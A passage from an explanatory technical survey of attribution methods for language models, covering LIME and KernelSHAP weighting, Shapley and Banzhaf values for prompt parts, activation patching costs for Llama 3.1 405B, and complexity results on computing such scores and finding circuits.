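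A sample can still be small for the number of scores estimated from it. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to score 100 adjectives that could appear in an instruction before a multiple-choice question. The value was 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and the fit used 200 masks per question, with five questions from each of 57 subjects. The rankings of the adjectives barely agreed between most models. For example, the correlation was −0.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, though it reached 0.440 between o3 and GPT-4o mini. Malmqvist concludes that each family of models has its own sensitivities. That may be right, but 200 right-or-wrong outcomes are not much data for 100 coefficients, and sampling noise would also push such correlations towards zero.

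### How LIME weights the masks

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on many masks too, and its coefficients are the scores. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model in the neighbourhood of one prompt. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard implementation does:

1. Pick how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then pick which words at random. If a word occurs several times, delete every occurrence.
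2. Do this 5,000 times, run the model on each altered text, and record the probability of the class of interest.
3. Give each altered text a weight that falls as the number of removed words rises.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results.

To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many words get a score. They choose the K most useful words with lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the linear model to those words alone.

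The weight in step 3 depends only on r, the share of the words that the mask removes:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − r))² / 2ν² )

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls. For a text of ten distinct words, the formulas for LIME and KernelSHAP give the following weights. The two columns use different scales, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Words removed | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
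|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME gives very little weight to texts with hardly any words left, because it is designed to describe the model's behaviour on texts close to the original. KernelSHAP gives these texts as much weight as nearly complete ones.

Even weighting all eight masks equally changes the scores for "never fails to impress". An ordinary linear fit then gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. *Explaining by Removing* proves that such a fit always yields the Banzhaf values, another score from game theory. A part's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all sets of the other parts, with each set counted equally. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) bases an estimator on a similar regression. Unlike KernelSHAP, the equal-weight fit doesn't have to match the true value for the full phrase, and it predicts 1.75 instead of 3. In this small example,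 KernelSHAP's two constraints explain the whole difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley values.

LIME's settings also change the scores. With its default mask sampling and weights, and an unlimited number of samples, the formula gives about 0.35 each for "never" and "fails" and 0.30 for "impress".

| Method | "never" | "fails" | "impress" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
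| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Linear fit, LIME defaults | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

All four rows use the same table of model outputs. Nearly complete phrases dominate LIME's fit, so LIME ranks the words in the same order as the leave-one-out scores do, though by a small margin.

The bandwidth ν can change the sign of a score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient with ν around 0.1 and a positive one with ν above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose ν and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

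Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no linear surrogate may be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the prompt, and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits. The usual measure of surrogate fit is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the surrogate) / (sum of squared deviations of the model's outputs from their mean)

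A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the mean has a negative R². The equal-weight fit above has an R² of only 0.39, even on the masks used to fit it. The other 61% of the variance comes from interactions between words, such as "never" reversing "fails", which no set of three separate word scores can represent.

### A language model as a classifier

LIME and SHAP were designed for models that return a number, such as the probability that a review is positive. Christoph Molnar, who writes books on interpretable machine learning, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is a model of this kind. It is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5.

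His example is the eight-token question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" The model he used gave "No" a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%. To explain that answer, someone picks "No" as the class, switches input tokens on and off, and measures how the log-probability of "No" changes. Each of the eight tokens then gets a score, which is positive if its presence made "No" more likely.

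SHAP and LIME explain a longer answer one token at a time. After explaining "No", they append it to the prompt, hold it fixed, and explain the next token. A six-token answer to an eight-token question therefore gets 48 scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens.

Molnar names two practical obstacles. The first is the number of calls to the model, which he expects to be at least a couple of hundred per explanation. The second is access to probabilities. GPT-5 and Claude do not provide any, and some other commercial models provide them only for the few most likely tokens. It is still possible to record whether the most likely token changes, but that misses any shift in probability too small to change it.

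He shows that the methods can run on a language model with little modification. But someone who asks why a model gave a certain answer is usually asking about the content of the whole answer, and they would have to piece together that explanation themselves from a table of 48 scores.

### Choosing the parts and removing them

Tokens are the most obvious parts to score, but they are often poor choices. Miglani and colleagues point out that a tokeniser can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a Florida city that does not exist. They let the user define parts of any size and group parts that belong together, such as a city and its state or a name and its pronoun. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use a grammatical parser to divide long texts into sentences, phrases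 and words. They surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones that also went into finer detail.

A part can also be a whole worked example. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample film reviews with their labels and then asked it to classify a fifth, clearly positive review. All four samples had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive", measured against a prompt without samples. The lowest value, −0.2751, belonged to the only positive review among them, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" This would have been hard to see from scores for individual words.

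Some parts of the prompt should never be masked. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who study models that answer questions about images, score the image and the words of the question but never remove the answer instructions or the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Without them, the model might stop answering in the expected format, and the scores would partly measure that failure.

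The user also has to decide how to remove part of the prompt. LIME deletes words by default, which can leave fragments such as "The said that". Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead block the model's attention to the removed tokens, which requires control over the model's internal computation. The other common option is to substitute something plausible. Miglani and colleagues used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, ending in "His personal interests include", and computed Shapley values for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking".

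| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

The city contributed most to golf, while the male name and pronoun made golf more likely and cooking less likely. These scores are relative to the substitutes. If "Sarah" replaces "Dave", the score measures the effect of "Dave" compared with "Sarah". If the substitute is drawn at random from common first names, the score compares "Dave" with a typical name. Neither score measures the effect of having a name at all, as deletion might. Molnar also notes that substitution produces more plausible sentences but changes what the explanation means.

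A word's position also affects its score. In Malmqvist's experiment, "academic" had an average score of −0.006 for GPT-4o mini when the instruction came before the question and +0.009 when it came after. A score therefore applies to a word at a particular place in a particular prompt. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, which suits classifiers that only count words, but for a language model this gives a single score to occurrences that may have opposite effects.

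### Turning generated text into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, the standard metric for a whole answer is the log-probability of the original answer given the altered prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average it over the ℓ tokens y₁, …, y_ℓ of the answer:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Miglani and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which multiplies every score by ℓ and leaves the ranking unchanged. For each mask, one forward pass over the altered prompt followed by the original answer gives all the probabilities in the formula, so the model does not have to generate a new answer.

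When the model returns only text, the user has to collect its answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar that answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several such measures, including BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The text-based measures gave similar but not identical rankings of the parts of a prompt. The rank correlation between BERTScore and a measure based on a summarisation model was 0.75 in one setting and 0.83 in another. Rankings based on log-probability differed clearly from those of all the text-based measures.

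They then removed the highest-scoring parts of articles and checked how much a model's summaries changed. Removing the parts chosen by log-probability had a large effect by all three measures they used, so they recommend log-probability where it is available. Where it is not, BERTScore came closest to reproducing its results. But the practitioners in their survey judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful than the log-probability ones. These practitioners saw only the article, the summary and the coloured highlights, so their answers show which explanations look convincing.

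Any measure of similarity to the original answer shows how much the answer changed, but not in which direction. The method in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) shares this limitation. The thesis adapts LIME to generated text by fitting a linear surrogate to the Wasserstein distance between the outputs for the original and altered prompts, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. It weights the altered prompts by how close they are in meaning to the original, whereas LIME counts removed words. A high score shows that the output is sensitive to a word, but not what that word makes the model write.

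A value function can also target a specific behaviour. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues wanted to know when a model answers a question about an image without using the image, for example by calling a banana yellow when the pictured one is another colour. Their value function measures how close the model's answer probabilities are to those it produces when given only the text. A positive score means that a part of the input moves the model towards its text-only answer. Computing the score does not require knowing the correct answer.

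*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) presents a method for models that return only text. It deletes tokens from the prompt and compares each new answer with the original by TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. A paraphrase in different words therefore counts as a large change, and an added "not" counts as a small one. The method always tests removing each token on its own, plus a random selection of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity when it is kept minus the average when it is removed.

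Horovicz and Goldshmidt present these scores as estimates of Shapley values, but over all masks the formula, a difference between two plain averages, gives the Banzhaf value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on scoring training examples, points out that only the Banzhaf value, among related scores, has this form. For "never fails to impress", the formula gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 before normalisation, which are not the Shapley values even though all eight masks are used. With only the masks that remove one word, the smallest sample the method allows, the formula gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so "impress" gets a negative score although it raises the rating in every context.

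The main test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into instructions from a public dataset and checked whether those words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when Llama 3 was prompted to judge the words directly. TokenSHAP's gap was the largest, but random scores, which should produce no gap on average, produced one of 0.017, about half as large.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

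The Shapley axioms assume that each mask has one fixed value. Language models usually choose their words at random from the predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same altered prompt can produce different answers and therefore different values. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which axioms still hold despite this randomness for four ways of computing the scores. They left out the linearity axiom, which plays no role in their method.

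| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new run each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula, stored results | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula in a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency fails if the model runs again each time a value is needed, because the proof relies on equal values cancelling. The value of "never" alone, for example, is added when "never" arrives first and subtracted when another word joins it. If one run returns −1 and the other −0.8, the two don't cancel and the difference stays in the total.

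The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are conditional. They guarantee a score of zero if adding the part left the value unchanged in every observed comparison. When answers are random, the two runs in each comparison will usually differ a little, so this will rarely happen, even for a word that has no influence on the model. Naudot and colleagues say they are not claiming that the condition is likely to hold. In practice, an irrelevant word gets a small score that varies from one explanation to the next.

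Caching the first result for each mask and reusing it restores all three axioms, because every mask then has a single value. It also saves many runs. However, the explanation then describes one set of random answers as if the model always gave them, so it can look more certain than the model's behaviour warrants. Averaging several runs of each mask reduces the noise, but the scores still do not add up exactly if each use of a mask gets a new average.

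The sliding window is a compromise between leave-one-out scores and full Shapley values. It takes a few neighbouring parts at a time, computes their Shapley values while keeping everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages the results for parts that fall into several windows. A window of one part gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives ordinary Shapley values. On "never fails to impress", a window of two words gives "never" 0.5, "fails" 1.5 and "impress" 1.5. These scores violate efficiency, since they add up to 3.5 instead of 3. They also violate symmetry, since "never" and "fails" differ only because "fails" is in the middle and falls into both windows. Naudot and colleagues prove both failures with a four-part example. The scores they print for it leave out the parts outside the window, which their algorithm keeps, but both properties fail either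 way.

They also compared the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, using prompts that listed between 4 and 10 symptoms and asked for the likeliest disease. They scored each mask by how similar in meaning the new answer was to the original. The reference was the Shapley formula with new runs. Stored results matched it most consistently as the number of symptoms varied, leave-one-out scores fluctuated most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between. The reference scores were random, so even a second run of the same method would not have matched them perfectly.

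## How many forward passes the methods need, by calculation

The computing time for an explanation is the number of forward passes multiplied by the time one pass takes, and both can be calculated before an experiment starts. For one large model and one prompt, the total can range from minutes to centuries on a single GPU, depending mostly on how finely the experimenter divides the model or the prompt.

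### Counting the runs

For each prompt pair, activation patching needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one patched run per score. With C components, T token positions and P prompt pairs, a full sweep therefore takes

passes = P × (C × T + 2)

Patching each component at all positions at once removes the factor T. Sweeping in both directions, noising and denoising, doubles C × T.

C can be a few dozen layers or several million neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each combination needs its own forward pass. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes by the number of pairs, and even their reduced version of the Mary-and-John task had 120 pairs. They add that patching larger components on short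 prompts, as is common in the literature, is no problem.

Models have more connections, or edges, than components. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counted more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2-2B, which has only 208 attention heads. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two models that control robots. Even the layers were so numerous that they screened them with gradients before checking the most promising ones by exact patching.

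For methods that mask the prompt, the count depends on n, the number of parts.

| Method | Forward passes for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | n + 1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ |
| Shapley values from m sampled orders | m × (n − 1) + 2 |
| LIME or KernelSHAP | the number of masks the user samples |
| Removing every pair of parts, for interactions | n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 |

All sampled orders share the empty and the full prompt, and each passes through n − 1 masks between them, so the total is roughly m × n. The entry for LIME does not contain n, so it understates the computation needed for long prompts, where the surrogate has to estimate a coefficient for every distinct word. LIME's default of 5,000 masks provides 500 per coefficient for a text of ten distinct words, but only five for a text of a thousand.

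The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. For a prompt with n parts, the number of groups of up to d parts grows roughly as nᵈ, so a prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Each mask can give a regression data on many groups, but the usual methods still have to list every group as a candidate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 inputs.

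### From passes to operations

A forward pass uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. This gives a simple estimate:

operations per pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The estimate leaves out the work of comparing token positions in the attention heads, which involves no parameters. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) adds 2 × layers × context length × attention width per token for this work. In Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this adds about 0.5% to the estimate for a 1,000-token prompt and about 50% for a 100,000-token prompt.

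Doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the computation needed to patch every position, because there are twice as many passes and each processes twice as many tokens. The same is true of Shapley values for individual tokens with a fixed number of orders. LIME's computation only doubles if the number of masks is fixed, but its fit becomes less reliable.

### Llama 3.1 405B on a prompt of 1,000 tokens

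Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so outsiders can patch it, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions. It has 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads and 53,248 MLP neurons, which makes 16,128 heads and 6.7 million neurons in all. One forward pass on 1,000 tokens takes

2 × 405 billion × 1,000 = 8.1 × 10¹⁴ operations

When Meta trained the model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, each GPU performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 41% of its peak speed. At that rate, a forward pass takes one GPU about two seconds. The table applies this figure to a single prompt, or to a single prompt pair for patching.

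| Experiment | Forward passes | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each head at all positions at once | 16,128 | 9 hours |
| Patch the residual stream after each layer, at each position | 126,000 | 71 hours |
| Patch each head at each position | 16 million | 380 days |
| Patch each neuron at each position | 6.7 billion | 430 years |
| Leave-one-out score for each token | 1,001 | 34 minutes |
| LIME with 5,000 masks | 5,000 | up to 2.8 hours |
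| Shapley values of tokens, 100 sampled orders | 100,000 | up to 56 hours |
| Exact Shapley values of 10 parts | 1,024 | up to 35 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values of 20 parts | 1.05 million | up to 25 days |
| Exact Shapley values of 30 parts | 1.07 billion | up to 69 years |

The masking figures are upper limits because deleting words shortens the prompt. LIME's masks and SHAP's random orders both keep about half of the tokens on average, so deletion roughly halves the time. Replacing words with others saves no time because the prompt stays at its full length.

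The neuron sweep would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations for one prompt pair. Meta's compute budget for training the model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so sweeping seven pairs would take about as much computation as the training run. A single pair would take nearly ten days on all 16,384 GPUs.

Patching whole heads is practical. Sixteen GPUs would finish the 9 GPU-hours of work in about 34 minutes. But a result from one prompt pair is weak evidence about the model in general, and 100 pairs would take 38 GPU-days. Explaining 100 prompts with 100 sampled orders each takes up to 234 GPU-days.

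Shorter prompts and larger parts lower these figures. On a prompt of 14 tokens, the length of the Mary-and-John sentence, patching each head at each position takes 1.8 GPU-hours instead of 380 GPU-days, and even the neuron sweep falls to about a month. Dividing the 1,000 tokens into 50 sentences and scoring those takes only about 5,000 passes for 100 orders, or at most 2.8 GPU-hours.

Patching the edges between attention heads, instead of the heads themselves, increases the number of passes. Llama 3.1 405B has 129 million pairs of heads in different layers. Running one pass for each pair, with all positions patched together, would take about eight GPU-years.

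### What raises or lowers the cost

A patched run is identical to the unpatched one until the computation reaches the patch, so an experimenter who has stored the intermediate results can start at the patched layer. This skips half of the layers on average. A patch at one position also leaves all earlier positions unchanged, because information moves only forwards through the text. That skips half of the positions on average, so a sweep over layers and positions needs about a quarter of the full computation. The 380 GPU-days for heads become about 95, and the 430 GPU-years for neurons become about 108, which is still impractical.

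Masked prompts can share work too, up to the first token that differs. The model stores keys and values, the vectors that attention heads read from earlier positions, and reuses them for every prompt with the same beginning. Llama 3.1 405B needs about half a gigabyte to store them for 1,000 tokens. How much this saves depends on where the changes are:

- If 900 tokens of fixed instructions precede a 100-token question, and only the question is under study, each run has to process at most 100 tokens instead of 1,000.
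- Leave-one-out scores for a whole prompt save about half, since the removed token is in the middle on average.
- LIME's random masks usually remove something near the beginning of the text, which leaves little to reuse.

Batching, or processing many altered runs together, lets the GPUs read the weights from memory once per batch instead of once per run, though the number of operations stays the same. This can save a lot of time on short prompts, where reading the weights may take longer than the arithmetic. Kang and colleagues point out that their masks can all run in parallel, and the same is true of any experiment that chooses its masks or patches in advance. The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second comes from training with very large batches, so a program that runs one short prompt at a time will take longer than the table's estimates.

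The size of the weights also determines how many GPUs an experiment needs at once. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running the model requires either at least two such servers or storing the weights at lower precision.

A mixture-of-experts model needs far fewer operations per pass than an ordinary model of the same size, but just as much memory. In Llama 4, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), the mixture-of-experts layers process each token with one shared expert and one of 128 others, while all the weights stay in memory. The estimate of two operations per parameter therefore applies only to the parameters that a token uses. In patching, a changed activation can also lead later layers to choose different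 experts, so the patched run may use weights that neither original run used.

Long answers increase the compute needed only if the model has to generate them again. If the token probabilities are available, one pass per mask covers the whole answer, so Molnar's 48 scores for an eight-token question and a six-token answer need no more passes than eight scores would. Otherwise, the model has to generate a new answer for every mask. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer, each run processes 11 times as many tokens as the prompt alone, and the 56 GPU-hours for Shapley values become about 620. Generation is also less efficient because the model produces one token at a time. Repeating each mask to average out randomness multiplies the compute again.

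Storing activations for patching takes relatively little memory. For 1,000 tokens, the neuron activations of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each head outputs 128 numbers per token, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), so the outputs of all heads take up about 4 gigabytes.

Computing gradients takes more memory, because a backward pass uses intermediate results from throughout the forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a standard remedy for training, which is to discard these results and recompute them with one more forward pass. Explanations can also skip the weight gradients, which *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, counts as half of a backward pass. The two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching therefore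 take about as much compute as three forward passes. For Llama 3.1 405B, estimating all 6.7 billion neuron effects this way takes about six GPU-seconds.

### What complexity theory proves

Computing exact Shapley values from a model's outputs alone requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masks. The Shapley formula gives every mask some weight, so a wrong assumption about even one untested mask would change the scores.

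Access to the weights can make Shapley values quicker to compute. In a linear model, adding a part has the same effect in every context, so its Shapley value follows directly from its coefficient. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that exact scores are also quick to compute for decision trees and random forests if the features are independent of one another. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activation functions, computing them is #P-hard even with independent features.

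#P is a class of counting problems. A problem in the better-known class NP asks whether a puzzle has a solution, where any proposed solution is quick to check, and the corresponding problem in #P asks how many solutions there are. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that researchers generally regard #P as significantly harder than NP. A fast algorithm for one #P-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

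The proof uses the efficiency axiom. Van den Broeck and colleagues define the value of a mask as the model's expected output when the removed features take random values. The scores then add up to the model's actual output minus its expected output over random inputs, so subtracting the sum of the exact scores from the actual output gives the expected output. For logistic regression, one could use the expected output to count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is #P-hard. A sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, so the result also applies to networks of these neurons.

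*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that answering yes-or-no questions about exact scores is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU activations, which read their input one token at a time. Van den Broeck and colleagues also considered random replacements drawn from the rows of a real dataset, where the features can depend on one another. They found that computing exact scores with these replacements is #P-hard even for decision trees.

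The logistic regression proof depends on averaging over random replacements, which is not how people usually mask a prompt. The proof does not apply if they delete words or always insert the same substitute, because the subtraction then yields only the output for the empty prompt, which a single run gives. The argument about untested masks still applies, but only for someone who treats the model as a black box.

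A circuit is the smallest set of components that produces a behaviour. Scoring each component separately takes one run per component, but the scores do not identify the circuit when some components can compensate for others. The circuit could be any of the 2ᶜ subsets of a model's c components, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components. In one version, the experimenter chooses a set of neurons, gives them their activations from input y, and gives all other neurons activations from other inputs. The set is a solution if the network still produces its output for y. Finding a solution with at most k neurons is NP-hard, and the problem remains difficult when the search is restricted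 to shallow networks or small sets. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find a solution whose size is guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

These results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They expect the results to be relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. A search over a few dozen whole layers is a much smaller problem.

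The problem is easier if the set need not be the smallest. An experimenter can then efficiently find a set that produces the behaviour, along with one neuron in it whose removal breaks the behaviour. Patching all neurons reproduces the output for y, and patching none does not, so if the experimenter removes neurons from the full set in any fixed order, the behaviour must break at some step. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each test, would find such a step in about 23 tests for a network with 6.7 million neurons.

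The resulting set can contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a widely used automated method, which removes one component at a time as long as the behaviour remains, is suited to finding such sets. This would help explain why published circuits often include unnecessary parts. Sun cites their result as a reason to give each edge its own score instead of searching for a minimal circuit.

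### Why estimates can still be good

Some networks can be easier than the worst case. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use the network's weights to calculate upper and lower limits on its output for whole groups of masks at once. If the two limits for a group are equal, the algorithm is finished with that group. Otherwise, it splits the group in two. On small networks for tabular data, the algorithm found exact scores with up to 2²⁵ masks, while a program that tests every mask ran out of memory above 2²⁰.

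In one case, the algorithm scored 64 image regions for a small image classifier. There are 2⁶⁴ possible masks, about 18 billion billion, but it finished in 34 seconds because the classifier's output was constant over large groups of masks. For three datasets with fewer than 60 features, however, it could not find tight limits in the time and memory available. The experiment shows that exact scores can sometimes be computed despite the hardness results, but it doesn't show that this is possible for a transformer, because none of the networks was a language model.

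Estimation is the more general way to reduce the number of passes, since a quantity that is hard to compute exactly can be easy to approximate. With 20 parts, a mask that keeps ten of them enters a part's Shapley value with a weight of about one in 1.8 million. If the metric is a probability, leaving that mask out changes the score by at most 0.0000006. Opinion polls work for much the same reason. A random sample of a thousand voters usually comes within a few percentage points of the result from counting every ballot.

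How many orders are enough depends on the accuracy required. A bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) implies that all n scores are within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled orders m satisfies

m ≥ (2r² / ε²) × ln(2n / δ)

where r is the range of the metric. The number of parts appears only inside the logarithm. If the metric is a probability, so that r = 1, then getting every score within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 orders for 100 parts and 2,100 for 1,000 parts. Each order still needs about n passes, so the total grows a little faster than n, but nowhere near as fast as 2ⁿ.

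For Llama 3.1 405B and 1,000 tokens, 2,100 orders take up to 50 GPU-days. With the 100 orders in the table, the formula guarantees only that the errors are below 0.46, which is nearly useless for a probability. The formula allows for a token's effect to vary across the metric's whole range from one order to the next, but most tokens in a long prompt probably have much smaller effects. If a token's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02, averaging 100 of them gives a standard error of 0.002.

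*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes error bounds that use this variance when it is known. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives bounds that hold for a finite number of samples. In practice, an experimenter has to estimate the variance from the sampled contributions. If a word matters only in rare combinations, a small sample may contain none of them and make the score look more certain than it is.

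SHAP scores can also be hard to estimate. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies logical formulas that are true if at least one of several combinations of conditions holds. It shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can get within a chosen percentage of the true score for every such formula. Neural networks can represent these formulas, so no efficient method can guarantee that accuracy for all networks either.

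This is consistent with the guarantee for sampled orders, which limits the absolute error. Keeping the error within a given percentage takes many more orders when the score is small. To get within 10% of a score of 0.001, ε must be 0.0001, and the formula gives about two billion orders.

Arenas and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can always tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can easily separate a token that scores 0.3 from one that scores 0.01, but it may need an enormous number of passes to correctly order two tokens with nearly equal scores. Someone who wants only the few most influential tokens can stop sampling once their scores are clearly above the rest, but the ranking of the remaining tokens will be unreliable.

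## What can be proved about the meaning of the scores

Noising a component is mathematically the same kind of experiment as deleting a word, because both change one part and keep all the others. A noising effect is therefore a component's leave-one-out score, and some results about scores for words have counterparts for components.

### One comparison out of many

Suppose the parts are n attention heads, and the value of a set of heads is the metric when the experimenter corrupts all the other heads. Noising one head compares the metric with no heads corrupted to the metric with only that head corrupted. This comparison has a weight of 1/n in the head's Shapley value, or 1/144 in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The rest of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least one other head is corrupted too.

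Leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values when the effects of the parts add up, because each part then makes the same change to every set. So when the two scores differ, the parts must interact. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) goes too far in concluding that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case. Its own proof that attention flow (a measure of how much attention passes through each token) gives Shapley values relies on a case where the effects add up.

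Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ when two components carry the same essential information and either one is enough for the model to work as before. Both components then have a leave-one-out score of zero, but each has a positive Shapley value equal to half of their joint effect.

### Shapley values for attention heads

*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual model, to find heads that reduce its accuracy in particular languages. Each head was given a gate that sets its output to zero when closed. The value of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on 512 examples with only those gates open, minus its accuracy with all gates closed. Evaluating one set therefore takes 512 forward passes, and exact Shapley values would require evaluating all 2¹⁴⁴ sets.

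Held and Yang sampled random orders instead and used two rules to stop early. Under one rule, they abandoned an order once fewer than half of the heads remained. This avoids about half of the runs, but it also excludes small sets of heads from the average, which moves the scores from Shapley values towards leave-one-out scores. They wanted this bias because they were interested in what a head does when most of the network is present.

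The other rule stops sampling a head once its value is very likely positive, since they were looking only for harmful heads. It uses a bound on the error after t samples with standard deviation σ and range R:

|estimate − true value| ≤ σ √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t

With their settings, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the last term alone is about 10.2/t. A head that adds one percentage point to accuracy needs more than 1,000 samples before the rule can determine the sign of its contribution, even if every sample gives the same value. At 512 passes per sample, that is over 500,000 forward passes for one head.

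Removing the heads with clearly negative values often helped. In Chinese, removing nine heads raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy at labelling parts of speech in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%, though removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%. One head in layer six was helpful in Swahili but harmful in all 14 other languages.

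Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two older English models, for 67 grammatical constructions. They stopped sampling a head once it was clear whether its score was positive or negative. The sign is enough to decide which heads to remove, but they also grouped the constructions by the sizes of the head scores. Under their stopping rule, a score's margin of error can be almost as large as the score, so the groupings are based on imprecise scores.

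### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues simplify the problem to two parts, a component and everything that bypasses it. Each part can be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. In the invented example used earlier to compare noising and denoising, the metric takes these values:

| | Head clean | Head corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | 3.0 | 2.6 |
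| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | 1.0 | −1.0 |

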